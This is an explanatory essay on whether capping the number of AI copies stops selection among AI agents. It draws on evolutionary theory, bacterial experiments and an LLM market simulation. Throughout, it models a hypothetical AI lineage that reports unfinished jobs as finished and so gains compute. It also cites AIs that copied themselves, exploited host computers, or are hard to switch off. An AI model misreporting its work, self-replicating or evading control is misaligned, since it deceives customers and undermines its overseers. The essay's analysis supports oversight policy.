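# Selection on compute and influence among AI agents when the number of copies is capped

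## What is a cap on AI copies meant to stop?

A cap on AI copies limits how many instances of an AI system may run at the same time. Starting another copy takes only spare hardware and the file that holds the trained model, so developers can run a great many. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, a theoretical study from MIT (Lo and Zhao 2026), recounts how roughly 10,000 agents running at once at OpenAI took about 88 hours to prove that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time under smooth external forcing. Some biologists, philosophers and AI researchers worry that natural selection will act on systems that multiply this easily, much as it acts on bacteria, and will favor whichever systems are best at spreading. One remedy is to control how AI systems reproduce, and a cap on the number of copies is the simplest form of control.

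Suppose a regulator allows each AI lineage 100 copies, where a lineage is an AI system together with the copies and successors that inherit its traits. Two lineages, A and B, share a data centre with 2,000 chips and start with 1,000 each, or ten per copy. They do the same work equally well, except that A's copies tend to report half-finished jobs as finished. Customers read the reports, prefer A and pay for more of its work, so the data centre's owner moves chips from B to A. If the ratio of A's chips to B's grows by a fifth every quarter, A has about 1,350 chips and B about 650 after a year, and roughly 1,620 and 380 after two. Both lineages still run 100 copies, so an inspector who counts copies would find no violation.

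Suppose a cap keeps the number of copies in each lineage constant, but a lineage that habitually misreports goes from using half of a data centre's chips to four-fifths of them. Anyone who hopes to slow evolution with a cap has to work out whether limiting copies stops selection among AI agents, or whether selection continues through whatever the agents can still take from each other.

### Lewontin's three conditions

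Selection is a change in how common or weighty a trait is because its bearers do better than others. The usual test for whether it will occur goes back to the evolutionary geneticist Richard Lewontin. In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles:

- Variation: individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
- Differential fitness: the different types survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments.
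- Heredity: parents and offspring correlate in how much each contributes to future generations.

The population will evolve as long as all three conditions hold. The conditions don't require a particular mechanism of inheritance, so the correlation can come through culture or genes. They don't require scarcity either. In Lewontin's example, two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than either can use, and selection occurs if one strain divides faster.

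He also described a test-tube experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman and colleagues that shows how little selection requires. They mixed the building blocks of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, with an enzyme that copies it, and added a single RNA molecule as a template. Copying errors produced mutants. In the presence of a chemical that interferes with RNA synthesis, the ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0. If a mixture starts with equal amounts of each and those rates hold for 41 minutes, the ordinary RNA doubles ten times and the mutant about twenty, which leaves the mutant with more than 99.9 per cent of the mixture. Without the chemical both doubled every minute, so an even mixture would have stayed even. The mutant's differences were just as large and just as heritable in both cases, but selection occurred only when the growth rates differed. A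 cap on copies targets that same difference in growth rates.

Growth can be measured by counting individuals or by the resources they use. In 1970 Lewontin wrote of rates of survival and reproduction. By 1985 his wording had narrowed to variants that "leave different numbers of offspring", in a passage quoted in the book chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*. Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026) observe in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* that standard accounts often reduce fitness to reproductive output, although their own simulations produced selection without reproduction. A few biologists, including Leigh Van Valen, have preferred to measure fitness by energy. For bacteria in broth the choice rarely matters much, since more cells usually eat more broth. For software, the number of copies and the compute they use can diverge,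 as they do in the data centre with 100 copies on each side.

### Do AI systems meet the conditions?

The broadest evidence comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish AI models for others to download and modify. Developers train a published model further on new data (fine-tuning) or compress it, then publish the result, so the models form family trees. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 1.86 million of these models. One tree starts from IBM's language model granite-3.1 and holds 146 descendants over five generations. Only two of granite-3.1's 18 direct children had children of their own.

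All three of Lewontin's conditions appear in some form. Models vary in licence, language and task. They show heredity, since models from one family resemble each other more than random pairs do. This heredity is unusual in that two models fine-tuned from the same parent are on average more alike than parent and child, because developers change models quickly and tend to change them in the same directions. Families also vary widely in size.

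Laufer and colleagues measured resemblance mainly on the descriptive data attached to each model, such as tags for its licence, language and task, and checked it against the written documentation. Their result is therefore good evidence that related models share such properties, but weak evidence about honesty, thrift with compute, or any other trait that would make selection worrying. They also counted published models rather than running copies, and a model with no descendants may be running on thousands of machines. Even in their data, which model ranks first depends on the measure of success. The model with the most children is FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, while the most downloaded is a classifier that detects explicit pictures.

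The best-known argument about where this leads is *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Hendrycks argued that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition between companies and between countries wears down their safety measures. He also argued that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends it. He concluded that the most influential future AI agents will probably be selfish.

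Hendrycks supported the first premise by taking Lewontin's conditions one at a time. He argued that agents will vary because users want specialists, and because some firms will loosen the rules they give their agents, say from "don't break the law" to "don't get caught breaking the law". Agents will inherit traits because developers build new systems by copying, adjusting or imitating old ones, and reuse the same data and architectures even when they train from scratch. He stressed that this needs no biological reproduction, since the Price equation, the standard mathematical description of how a trait's average changes under selection, requires only that one iteration resemble the next. He defined an AI system's fitness as its "degree of propagation", and expected agents to differ in it because people and other AIs will copy some and drop others. An agent's fitness rises if it is useful,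 if it merely looks useful, as lineage A does, or if it is hard to switch off. He reasoned that gaining influence and resources also raises fitness, because a better-equipped agent serves its owner better and its owner then spreads it further.

How well a cap answers this argument depends on what "propagation" means. If it means the number of running copies, a cap limits fitness itself. But Hendrycks used the word more loosely in his examples. He treated web browsers as an evolving population in which Google's Chrome beat Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and what spread was use, as people downloaded one and abandoned the other. Microsoft later based its next browser, Edge, on the technology underneath Chrome, and a limit on copies of Chrome would not have counted Edge. Hendrycks's conclusion is also about the most *influential* agents, and it assumes that whatever propagates will have the influence,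 which is doubtful under a cap.

Hendrycks offered his scenario as a possibility and called his illustrative stories speculative. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) assumes that people at first choose which systems get computing power, and how Darwinian the process can be while they do so remains in dispute. The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

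### Proposals to control AI reproduction

The most sweeping proposal appeared in PNAS in April 2026, in a paper by the virus evolution researcher Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry. *Evolvable AI* distinguishes two scenarios. In the "breeder" scenario, humans set the selection criteria and control which systems reproduce. In the "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises by itself in open environments, and human control erodes. To keep AI in the breeder scenario, the paper recommends gating replication, treating model variants as genetic material, and changing selection pressures so that they do not favour deception. The accompanying statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, says more bluntly that reproduction must stay under centralised human control that is "absolute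 and complete".

Their reason for taking such an absolute position is evolutionary. If control over reproduction is imperfect, selection favours systems with traits that help them escape it, just as an antibiotic that kills most bacteria leaves the resistant ones to multiply. Farmers could breed cattle for milk or meat without making them better at escaping, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may be what a system needs to escape. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) later added that breeders can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, so testing may miss a rare catastrophic failure. They also pointed to AI systems that had already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and to others that had exploited weaknesses in host computers to do so.

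They want a gate, which doesn't itself limit copies to a particular number. The gatekeeper could admit ten or ten million. A cap is one rule the gatekeeper might apply, and it would need the gate to work. The harm they worry about is ultimately a loss of resources. People and AI systems draw on the same ones, so an efficient self-replicator will sooner or later divert something humans need to survive. In this account, the number of copies matters because more copies divert more resources.

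Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, replied that regulators cannot act on the distinction between breeder and ecosystem until someone defines it in terms they can measure. Their proposed measures include whether a system can create instances on its own and whether its prompts, memories and tools persist in heritable form. They count market performance and user engagement as selection pressures, along with survival. Their proposed limits include a ban on systems acquiring cloud computing autonomously, which would restrict resources directly.

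Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) had earlier proposed an explicit limit on numbers for robots. *Robot Evolution* considers machines that reproduce with mutation, through 3D printing and automated assembly, and proposes that they do so only in one or a few central facilities. Staff there could track robot numbers, limit daily production, test each new robot before releasing it, and shut the whole process down with a "kill switch". The proposal addresses three dangers, but the production limit fits only multiplication well, in which a swarm strips an area of space, energy or materials as locusts strip a field. Maladaptation, in which robots evolve harmful ways of doing their assigned task, calls more for testing than for limiting numbers. Domination, in which robots become so capable that they end up arranging human life, does not require many robots. Eiben and colleagues imagined a lovable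 robot that entices a person into giving it extra energy or letting it reproduce. The limit would prevent it from reproducing but not from getting the extra energy.

Another reason to limit copies is that votes and stipends are given out per head, so anyone who can mass-produce minds could collect them. For this problem, the number of copies is the right thing to limit. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a set of tentative claims, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argued that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a society must either give up one person, one vote in its present form or regulate the making of such minds. A universal basic income has the same problem. Bostrom and Shulman also warned that unregulated evolution would let whatever reproduces best in the very short run override the values of governments and electorates. A cap that protects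 voting may do much less to address this Darwinian worry.

### Total caps and lineage quotas

"Limit the number of copies" can mean two rules with different effects. Here *a* and *b* are the numbers of copies that lineages A and B have running.

A total cap limits the combined number of copies in lineages A and B, for instance *a* + *b* ≤ 200. When a copy of B shuts down, A may fill its place, so 100 and 100 can become 150 and 50 within the cap. A lineage quota sets a separate limit for each lineage, such as *a* ≤ 100 and *b* ≤ 100, so only B can fill a place that B leaves empty.

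The daily production limit that Eiben and colleagues described is closer to the total cap. If a facility makes ten robots a day and each lasts 300 days, the population levels off at 3,000, but the rule does not determine whose offspring those robots are.

Both kinds of cap are meant to limit differential fitness. They leave variation and heredity unchanged. A's copies still misreport, B's still report accurately, and their successors take after them. The total cap limits the combined growth of all lineages, which is the right limit for a plague of locusts, but it doesn't limit how fast one lineage grows relative to another. The quota is meant to limit those relative rates. Once both lineages have filled their quotas, each has a growth rate of zero in copies, and on that measure they are like the two RNAs in the tube without the chemical.

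Unlike a total cap, a quota also requires a rule for where one lineage ends and the next begins. If a fine-tuned version of A counts as a new lineage, A's owner can gain another 100 places with each fine-tune. If it counts as A, the regulator has to trace descent, which is complicated when a model has several parents, as some merged models on Hugging Face do. Rana and Singh want developers to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools and model merges, and a quota would be hard to enforce without similar records.

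Suppose the records exist and the quota holds. A lineage can then gain no more places than its own, but there are four other things it can gain:

- compute, the processing power on which its copies run;
- deployment share, the fraction of users, firms or tasks that rely on it;
- wealth, the money and other assets that it controls or that its owners spend on its behalf;
- influence, its effect on decisions, on other agents and on the design of successors.

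In the less optimistic of Hendrycks's two stories, companies let their AI agents spend company money, direct other AI systems, and hire and fire people. An agent could gain all these powers while running as a single copy.

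## Does fixing the total number of copies stop selection?

Under a total cap, the number of copies can stay at 200 for years while individual copies are replaced. A place opens for somebody's new copy whenever an agent finishes its job and shuts down, a firm retires an old version, or an owner stops paying the bill. If lineage A fills slightly more places than it vacates, it gains on lineage B while the total stays the same.

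In *The stagnation paradox*, the evolutionary biologist Hanna Kokko (2021) gives the example of a population with a million individuals of an old type and a million of a new type that multiplies, over some period, by a factor 1.7 times as large. With room to grow, the old type might double to 2 million while the new one reaches 3.4 million. If something holds the total at 2 million, the old type falls to 740,740 and the new one rises to 1,259,260. The new type ends up with 63 per cent of the population in both cases, so the cap prevents growth in total numbers but does not affect the change in shares.

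Once the old type has died out, each individual of the new type replaces itself once on average, so anyone who first measures growth then will find a factor of 1 and no sign of the 1.7. An inspector who records only the total number of copies will find the same from the start.

### The Moran process

Kokko's arithmetic leaves out luck. A new variant usually begins as a single copy, and a single copy can easily vanish before it has multiplied, however good it is. The standard model of a population of constant size, which the statistician Patrick Moran proposed in 1958, includes that risk. Suppose there are *N* places. As *Counterintuitive properties of the fixation time in network-structured populations* (2014) sets it up, ordinary individuals with a fitness of 1 hold *N* − 1 of them, and one mutant with fitness *r* holds the last. Two things then happen at every step:

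- One individual reproduces. Each one's chance of doing so is proportional to its fitness, so a mutant with *r* = 1.1 is 10 per cent likelier to reproduce than any particular ordinary individual.
- One individual disappears, with the same chance for everybody, and the newborn takes its place.

For AI agents, *N* is the total cap, and a birth is a new copy starting in a place that another copy has just left. With 100 places, the variant gains its second place at the first step with a probability of 1.1/100.1 × 99/100, or about 1.09 per cent. It loses its only place with a probability of 99/100.1 × 1/100, or about 0.99 per cent. Otherwise its count stays the same. A gain is 1.1 times as likely as a loss, however many places the variant holds. Its count therefore moves up and down at random, with a slight tendency to rise, until it reaches 0 or 100, where it stays.

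The tilt is enough to work out the variant's chance of taking every place. Call that chance *P* when it has one copy. Because a loss is 1/*r* times as likely as a gain, each further copy adds 1/*r* times as much to the chance as the copy before it did. So a second copy adds *P*/*r*, a third adds *P*/*r*², and so on. A variant that already holds all *N* places has a chance of 1, so the whole series must add up to 1. Summing it gives the formula that follows from the derivation in *Fast and asymptotic computation of the fixation probability for Moran processes* (2015):

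*P* = (1 − 1/*r*) / (1 − 1/*r*ᴺ)

For *r* = 1.1 and 100 places, the numerator is 0.0909 and the denominator is almost exactly 1, because 1.1¹⁰⁰ is about 13,800. The variant therefore takes over about 9 per cent of the time. A neutral variant, with *r* = 1, takes over 1 time in 100, because each member of the population has the same chance of becoming everyone's ancestor.

Selection is stronger than a 9 per cent success rate may make it seem. Most failures come early, and the variant has a 48 per cent chance of disappearing before it gets a second copy. If it reaches ten copies, its chance of taking all 100 places is 61 per cent, and at fifty copies it is 99 per cent. New variants also keep arriving. If 25 variants with this advantage arrive one after another, the chance that at least one of them takes over is 91 per cent. A variant that is 10 per cent worse than the rest takes over about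 three times in a million.

Lineages A and B start with 100 copies each, under a total cap of 200. With a 10 per cent advantage, A takes all 200 places 99.99 per cent of the time. With a 1 per cent advantage, it does so 73 per cent of the time.

The size of the cap a regulator chooses hardly matters for a favoured variant. *On the Fixation Probability of Superstars* (2012) notes that *P* tends to 1 − 1/*r* as the population grows, so a variant with a 10 per cent advantage has the same 9 per cent chance under a cap of a million as under a cap of 100. Drift, or change through chance alone, begins to swamp the advantage only at very small numbers. With ten places, the favoured variant wins 15 per cent of the time and a neutral one 10 per cent.

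A tight cap does slow selection, because fewer copies produce fewer variants. Suppose one new copy in a thousand carries a 10 per cent improvement. Such an improvement takes over about once every 110 copy lifetimes when there are 100 places, and about once every 680 when there are ten.

The model measures time in steps, so the speed in days depends on how long copies last. With the same probabilities, a lineage with a 10 per cent advantage needs roughly 24 average lifetimes to go from half of the places to nine-tenths. That would take about 19 years for robots that each last 300 days, as in the earlier example of a capped facility, and about a day for software agents that each run for an hour. Selection can continue under a total cap because copies are replaced, and software copies can be replaced very quickly.

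The model assumes that any newborn can take any place and that the advantage stays at 10 per cent whatever the rest of the population is doing. If the first assumption is wrong, the formula can put a favoured mutant's odds too high or too low. *On the Fixation Probability of Superstars* points out that when newborns can replace only their neighbours in a network, certain networks give a favoured mutant better odds than the formula does. The second assumption is harder to check on paper.

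### Twelve flasks of bacteria

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with twelve small flasks of *E. coli*. Every day, researchers move 0.1 millilitres from each flask into 9.9 millilitres of fresh medium containing a little glucose, and discard the other 99 per cent of the bacteria. The transferred 1 per cent multiplies a hundredfold, or about 6.6 doublings, until the glucose runs out. Each flask's population therefore swings between roughly 5 million and 500 million cells every day, but the ceiling doesn't rise, because each day's glucose is the same. Nobody picks out cells with any particular trait. Lenski and Travisano (1995), in *Dynamics of Adaptation and Diversification*, stress that they only impose an environment and let natural selection act.

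The researchers freeze samples every 500 generations and can revive them, so they can grow evolved bacteria in competition with their ancestors in one flask. They define fitness as the evolved bacteria's growth rate in that competition divided by the ancestor's. The populations were about 35 per cent fitter than the ancestor after 2,000 generations and 48 per cent fitter after 10,000. Grant, Abdel Magid and colleagues report an advantage of about 70 per cent by 50,000 generations in *Changes in Cell Size and Shape During 50,000 Generations of Experimental Evolution*. If a mixed flask still grows a hundredfold in the day, a strain with a 70 per cent advantage that starts as half of the cells ends the day as about 89 per cent of them.

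Kokko dislikes this way of measuring fitness because the ratio divides by the ancestor's growth, so it is meaningless if the ancestor's population stays constant or shrinks. This hardly matters in the flasks, where fresh medium lets both strains grow every day, but it would matter a good deal for AI copies already at their cap.

The bacteria's adaptation slowed but did not stop over about 25 years of fixed glucose and daily dilution. Between generations 5,000 and 10,000, fitness rose by only 0.008 per thousand generations, compared with 0.108 early on, and Lenski and Travisano concluded in 1995 that the bacteria had probably "run out of ways" to become much better adapted. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, ran more than 1,100 further competitions with nine of the populations. All nine had become fitter between generations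 40,000 and 60,000, by 5.1 per cent on average. A curve with a ceiling had predicted a gain of 1.3 per cent, and a curve that slows down but never stops rising had predicted 3.9 per cent.

The experiment is still running. It returned to Michigan State University after some years in Texas, and *Return of the coli* (Barrick, 2025) reports that the team restarted it at 82,000 generations in September 2025. By late November they had frozen the samples for generation 82,500.

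One recent episode is a good picture of a takeover at a fixed ceiling. Alexa Morton, who managed the laboratory of Barrick in Texas, noticed that one flask had begun to produce red colonies on a test plate where it had always produced white ones. At generation 80,000 there had been one red colony among a hundred or so. At 80,500 about half were red, and at 80,767 all 54 that Morton counted were. That is less than four months of daily transfers. The mutation behind the colour has no effect on growth in the flask, so it presumably spread because it shared its cells with some other mutation that did help. (Morton had sequenced earlier red colonies to rule out contamination, but not yet the last 54.)

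Selection under a total cap may also settle into a mixture of types rather than a takeover like this. Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025) reports that Lenski's group often found branches with different mutations living side by side in one flask for long periods. The group had assumed that every useful mutation would drive its competitors extinct. The two-type Moran model with a constant advantage does not allow for such coexistence.

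The cells also changed in a way that matters for any rule based on counting individuals. All twelve populations evolved larger cells. Single strains that Grant and colleagues isolated averaged 1.49 times the ancestor's volume at 2,000 generations, 1.68 times at 10,000 and 2.55 times at 50,000. Measurements from the first 10,000 generations had already found fewer cells per flask but more total cell volume, and *Long-term experimental evolution decouples size and production costs in Escherichia coli* finds the same pattern over 60,000 generations, with lower maximum densities and higher maximum biomass. Evolved cells outnumber their ancestors when the two compete in one flask, but they yield fewer cells than the ancestor when each is grown alone. Daily cell counts without an ancestor for comparison would therefore have shown a modest decline during the generations in which fitness rose fastest.

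It is less clear whether selection favoured large cells as such. Within each population, fitness rose steeply with cell size over the first 10,000 generations. But when Lenski and Travisano compared the twelve populations at the same point in time, the ones with bigger cells were not reliably fitter. Cell size may have increased because it was tied to some other change that raised fitness. Grant and colleagues, who studied five times as many generations, do treat size and shape as important targets of selection. The possibility of a linked trait matters for AI agents because a trait that nobody rewards can change a lot if it is tied to one that is rewarded.

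The timing of removals also affects the speed of adaptation. Removing 99 per cent of a population at once discards most new mutations, but it gives the survivors room for more generations before the next removal. Izutsu, Lake and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of periodic bottlenecks on the dynamics of adaptive evolution*, examined a model that puts the optimum at roughly eightfold dilutions, much gentler than Lenski's hundredfold. Delaney, Letten and Engelstädter (2023), in *Frequent, infinitesimal bottlenecks maximize the rate of microbial adaptation*, argue that adaptation is fastest when removals are so small and frequent that they become continuous. A data centre where copies stop one at a time as their jobs finish is closer to continuous removal than to periodic mass removal. It is very uncertain whether the result carries over from microbes, but if it does, a full data centre in ordinary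 operation is close to the conditions under which adaptation is fastest.

### Twenty agents in a market

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) studied how a fixed-size population of language-model agents evolved. Each run had twenty agents and lasted 25 rounds. In every round, all twenty got the same arithmetic problem, the difference between two products of five-digit numbers. The agents all ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task.

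Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for each answer it submitted, right or wrong. After that the two markets differed:

- In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 and the length of the answer cost nothing.
- In the token market, a wrong answer cost nothing and each token of output, a word or a piece of one, cost 1.

An agent went bankrupt and was removed when its balance fell below zero. To replace it, the program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote that agent's prompt "with variation". The new agent started with the rewritten prompt and a balance of 1,000. The prompts provided variation and heredity, and bankruptcy provided turnover. The agents never learned the payment rules, got no feedback and had no memory, so none could have succeeded by scheming.

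As a control, Pilgrim and colleagues ran a third condition with no money in it. Each round the program removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten versions of agents that it also chose at random. Any change there would come from chance or from a bias in the rewriting. They ran each condition ten times, with these average results:

| | Accuracy market | Token market | Neutral control |
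|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, round 1 to round 25 | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Tokens per answer, round 1 to round 25 | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
| Replacements per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founding lineages left at the end | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Leading lineage's final share of places | 47% | 93% | 32% |

Each founder had begun with one place in twenty, or 5 per cent, so the leading lineage gained ground in all three conditions.

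In the control, where replacement was random and no lineage had an advantage, one lineage still grew by chance alone from 5 per cent of the places to about a third. The token market had almost the same turnover, two replacements a round, but its leading lineage ended up with nearly all the places. In eight of its ten runs, the whole final population descended from a single founder, which never happened in the control.

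The payment rules probably explain why the accuracy market was less lopsided. An agent there earns 100 for a right answer and loses a net 400 for a wrong one, so it breaks even at 80 per cent accuracy. Once most agents had passed that mark, few went bankrupt and few were replaced. In the token market an agent breaks even at 100 tokens, but the average agent was still using 160 in the last round, so agents kept going bankrupt and their places kept going to the lineage with the tersest prompts.

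Accuracy fell even though the token market neither rewarded nor penalized it. Across all 1,751 agents, including those in the control, the ones that wrote more also got more sums right (a correlation of 0.82), since the model does better when it works through the steps. Selection for short answers therefore lowered accuracy too. By the end, the prompts contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

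The rise in accuracy is weaker evidence of selection because accuracy also rose in the control, from 38 to 67 per cent. The control's rise was not statistically significant with ten runs, but the rewriting may well favour more careful prompts whatever the market rewards. The accuracy market still finished significantly above the control. The token market moved the population against any such bias, so selection is a much more likely cause there.

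Pilgrim and colleagues used one model and one kind of sum, and adjusted some settings in a pilot run. They describe the setup as akin to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic fitness function. The larger limitation for the question of caps is that they wrote the replacement rule themselves. A copy of a successful agent always replaced a bankrupt one, so differential reproduction was built in. The experiment shows that a constant population of twenty doesn't prevent selection when places pass from failed agents to successful ones. It doesn't show how often real markets work that way, or what happens when places can't pass between lineages. Profit also gave an agent only a chance to be copied, since agents couldn't spend their earnings on more compute or more customers.

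### What a lineage quota changes

If each of the twenty founders had a quota of one place, a bankrupt agent could be replaced only by a rewritten version of itself. The leading lineage's share would then stay at 5 per cent from round 1 to round 25 in every market. Likewise, the shares of A and B would stay constant if each had a quota of 100 places. These quotas stop selection on head count between lineages because no lineage can gain places from another.

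Copies within a lineage still replace one another. If A's 100 copies differ in their prompts, memories or fine-tuning, and new copies inherit those differences, the Moran process runs within A's quota as it did within the total cap. A variant of A that is 10 per cent more likely to be copied has the same 9 per cent chance of taking all 100 of A's places.

Lenski's flasks are a fair model of this arrangement. Each of the twelve populations has its own flask and glucose and can't spread into another's, so after more than 80,000 generations there are still twelve. All of them still adapted and evolved larger cells. A quota preserves lineages, but the worry about AI agents is mostly about their traits. If customers reward optimistic reports, misreporting could spread among both A's and B's copies even though there are always 100 of each.

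This makes a lineage awkward for the regulator to define. Counting every fine-tuned version of A as A stops its owner from collecting extra places, but it also puts more variation inside each quota for selection to act on. Requiring the copies in a quota to be identical and never change would prevent selection within a lineage, but it would also rule out ordinary updates and customisation.

Selection can continue even with a quota of one copy per founder. In the token market under that quota, a prompt that uses 309 tokens loses 209 units a round and goes bankrupt in the fifth round, and a rewritten version then takes its place. A prompt that uses fewer than 100 tokens never goes bankrupt, so it is never rewritten. Long-winded prompts would be replaced until a terse one happened to turn up, and the terse one would stay. The population would therefore drift towards short, wrong answers for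 as long as failed agents had successors, even though no lineage gained a place.

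## If every lineage's number of copies is frozen, what can still be selected?

The strictest rule on copies would fix each lineage's number and also forbid replacement. Lineages A and B would each keep their original 100 copies running indefinitely, and nobody could start, stop or alter one. This would end the kinds of selection described so far, which all work by replacing copies, but chips could still move between lineages.

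In the data centre example, each lineage again starts with 1,000 chips. A's copies still report unfinished jobs as finished, and customers still prefer them. Suppose A's compute therefore grows 5 per cent faster than B's in every period, which can be a week or a quarter. Two standard equations from evolutionary theory give the result, and neither uses the number of copies.

### The replicator equation for shares

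The definitions are:

- *R*ᵢ is the compute that lineage *i* controls in this period, here counted in chips.
- *s*ᵢ is its resource share, which is *R*ᵢ divided by the compute of all lineages together.
- *g*ᵢ is its growth factor, meaning its compute next period divided by its compute now. A factor of 1.05 is growth of 5 per cent, and 0.9 is a loss of a tenth.
- *ḡ* is the average growth factor, in which each lineage counts in proportion to its share: *ḡ* = *s*₁*g*₁ + *s*₂*g*₂ + …
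- A prime (′) marks the value in the next period.

Next period lineage *i* will control *R*ᵢ*g*ᵢ chips. Its new share is that number divided by the new total. Dividing both by the present total turns *R*ᵢ*g*ᵢ into *s*ᵢ*g*ᵢ and turns the new total into *ḡ*, so:

*s*ᵢ′ = *s*ᵢ*g*ᵢ / *ḡ*

This is the discrete replicator equation with *g* in place of fitness. Harper's *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) gives the equation for the proportions of types in a population. *The virial theorem and the Price equation* (2023) defines a subpopulation's fitness as its size after one generation divided by its size before, and *g* is the same ratio for compute.

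With A's factor at 1.05 and B's at 1, the average is 1.025, and A's new share is 0.5 × 1.05 / 1.025, or 51.2 per cent. The ratio of A's chips to B's grows by 5 per cent each period, so A has about 92 per cent after 50 periods and over 99 per cent after 100.

As in Kokko's capped population, only relative growth matters, because anything that multiplies every lineage's compute by the same number cancels out.

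The shares change fastest when the two lineages are about equal. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (Zhang, 2026) derives a continuous version for the capital of two kinds of trader, in which a share *s* changes at the rate *s*(1 − *s*) times the difference in growth rates. Lineage A gains 1.2 percentage points in the first period but about a third of a point in the fifty-first. It takes 45 periods to go from half of the chips to nine-tenths, and 49 more to reach 99 per cent.

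In Zhang's market, capital flows towards whatever performs better, so nobody has to reproduce. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) reaches the same kind of equation for farmers who trade with each other. Farms continually fail, at the same rate for every type of farmer, and existing farmers acquire the new farms in proportion to what they invest in expansion. Chips that wear out could work the same way. If the owner replaces a tenth of the chips each period, and A gets 5 per cent more of the new ones for its size than B does, A's lead still grows, but about ten times more slowly than if all the chips were replaced each period.

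### The Price equation, weighted by compute

To connect the shares to a trait, let *z* be the percentage of a lineage's unfinished jobs that it reports as finished. Suppose *z* is 50 for A and 10 for B.

Each lineage has 100 copies, so the average per copy is 30, and it stays there under the frozen rule. The average per chip weights each lineage by its share of compute: *z̄* = *s*₁*z*₁ + *s*₂*z*₂ + … It also starts at 30, but it changes when the shares change.

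George Price, a chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory late in life, published the general equation for such a change in 1970. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it in a few lines. The change in the average is Σ*s*ᵢ′*z*ᵢ′ − Σ*s*ᵢ*z*ᵢ, where Σ means a sum over all lineages. Adding and subtracting Σ*s*ᵢ′*z*ᵢ splits that into two parts:

Δ*z̄* = Σ(*s*ᵢ′ − *s*ᵢ)*z*ᵢ + Σ*s*ᵢ′(*z*ᵢ′ − *z*ᵢ)

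Putting the replicator equation in for *s*ᵢ′ then gives the usual form:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*g*, *z*) / *ḡ* + E(*g*Δ*z*) / *ḡ*

Cov(*g*, *z*), the covariance of growth and trait, is the average of *g* × *z* minus the product of the averages of *g* and *z*. It is positive when lineages with more of the trait grow faster. Δ*z* is the change in a lineage's own trait from one period to the next, and E is an average over lineages. These averages weight lineages by their share of compute. Frank calls the covariance term selection. The other term covers everything else that can change the average trait, and biologists often call it transmission.

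In the first period, the average of *g* × *z* is 0.5 × 1.05 × 50 + 0.5 × 1 × 10 = 31.25, and the product of their averages is 1.025 × 30 = 30.75. The covariance is the difference, 0.5. Dividing it by the average growth factor, 1.025, gives a rise of 0.49 points in the average of *z*. The transmission part is zero because nobody can alter a copy. If we weight each lineage by its number of copies instead, both growth factors are 1, so the covariance and the change are both zero.

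| Period | A's chips (of 2,000) | Misreporting, average per copy | Misreporting, average per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 1,024 | 30% | 30.5% |
| 10 | 1,239 | 30% | 34.8% |
| 50 | 1,840 | 30% | 46.8% |
| 100 | 1,985 | 30% | 49.7% |

If each chip handles the same number of jobs and both lineages leave the same fraction unfinished, the last column gives the chance that a customer with an unfinished job is wrongly told that it is finished. An inspector who tested randomly chosen copies would find 30 per cent in every period.

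The Price equation allows lineages to be weighted by compute rather than by copies. In *Price's equation made clear*, Gardner (2020) notes that each of *N* individuals usually has a weight of 1/*N*, but that one might want some to count for more, for instance because they are physically larger. The weights only have to be proportions that add up to one. Frank adds that the two populations in the equation don't have to be ancestors and descendants, so one can match each lineage with itself a period later. If a descendant comes from more than one lineage, Frank assigns a fraction of it to each ancestor. Borgstede (2025), in *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings*, extends the equation to cases where something is only partly a member of the parent or offspring population. A model merged from A's and B's would need that kind of treatment.

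Some theorists think the Price equation is empty. Frank quotes van Veelen and colleagues, who likened it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that you always have to score one goal more than your opponent. Gardner replied that a child learning football needs to know exactly that, and that the equation defines selection without predicting it. Frank called the equation a "mathematical tautology", meaning that it is an exact identity that holds whatever caused the change.

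The derivation shows that if A's compute keeps growing faster and A's trait stays the same, freezing the number of copies will not stop the average per chip from moving. It doesn't show that any AI lineage's compute will grow this way. The change in a single period also can't be extrapolated, because the covariance shrinks as B's share does. The average rises 0.49 points in the first period but only 0.14 points in period 50. A hundred periods at the first rate would take the average to 79 per cent, even though A itself misreports only half of the time.

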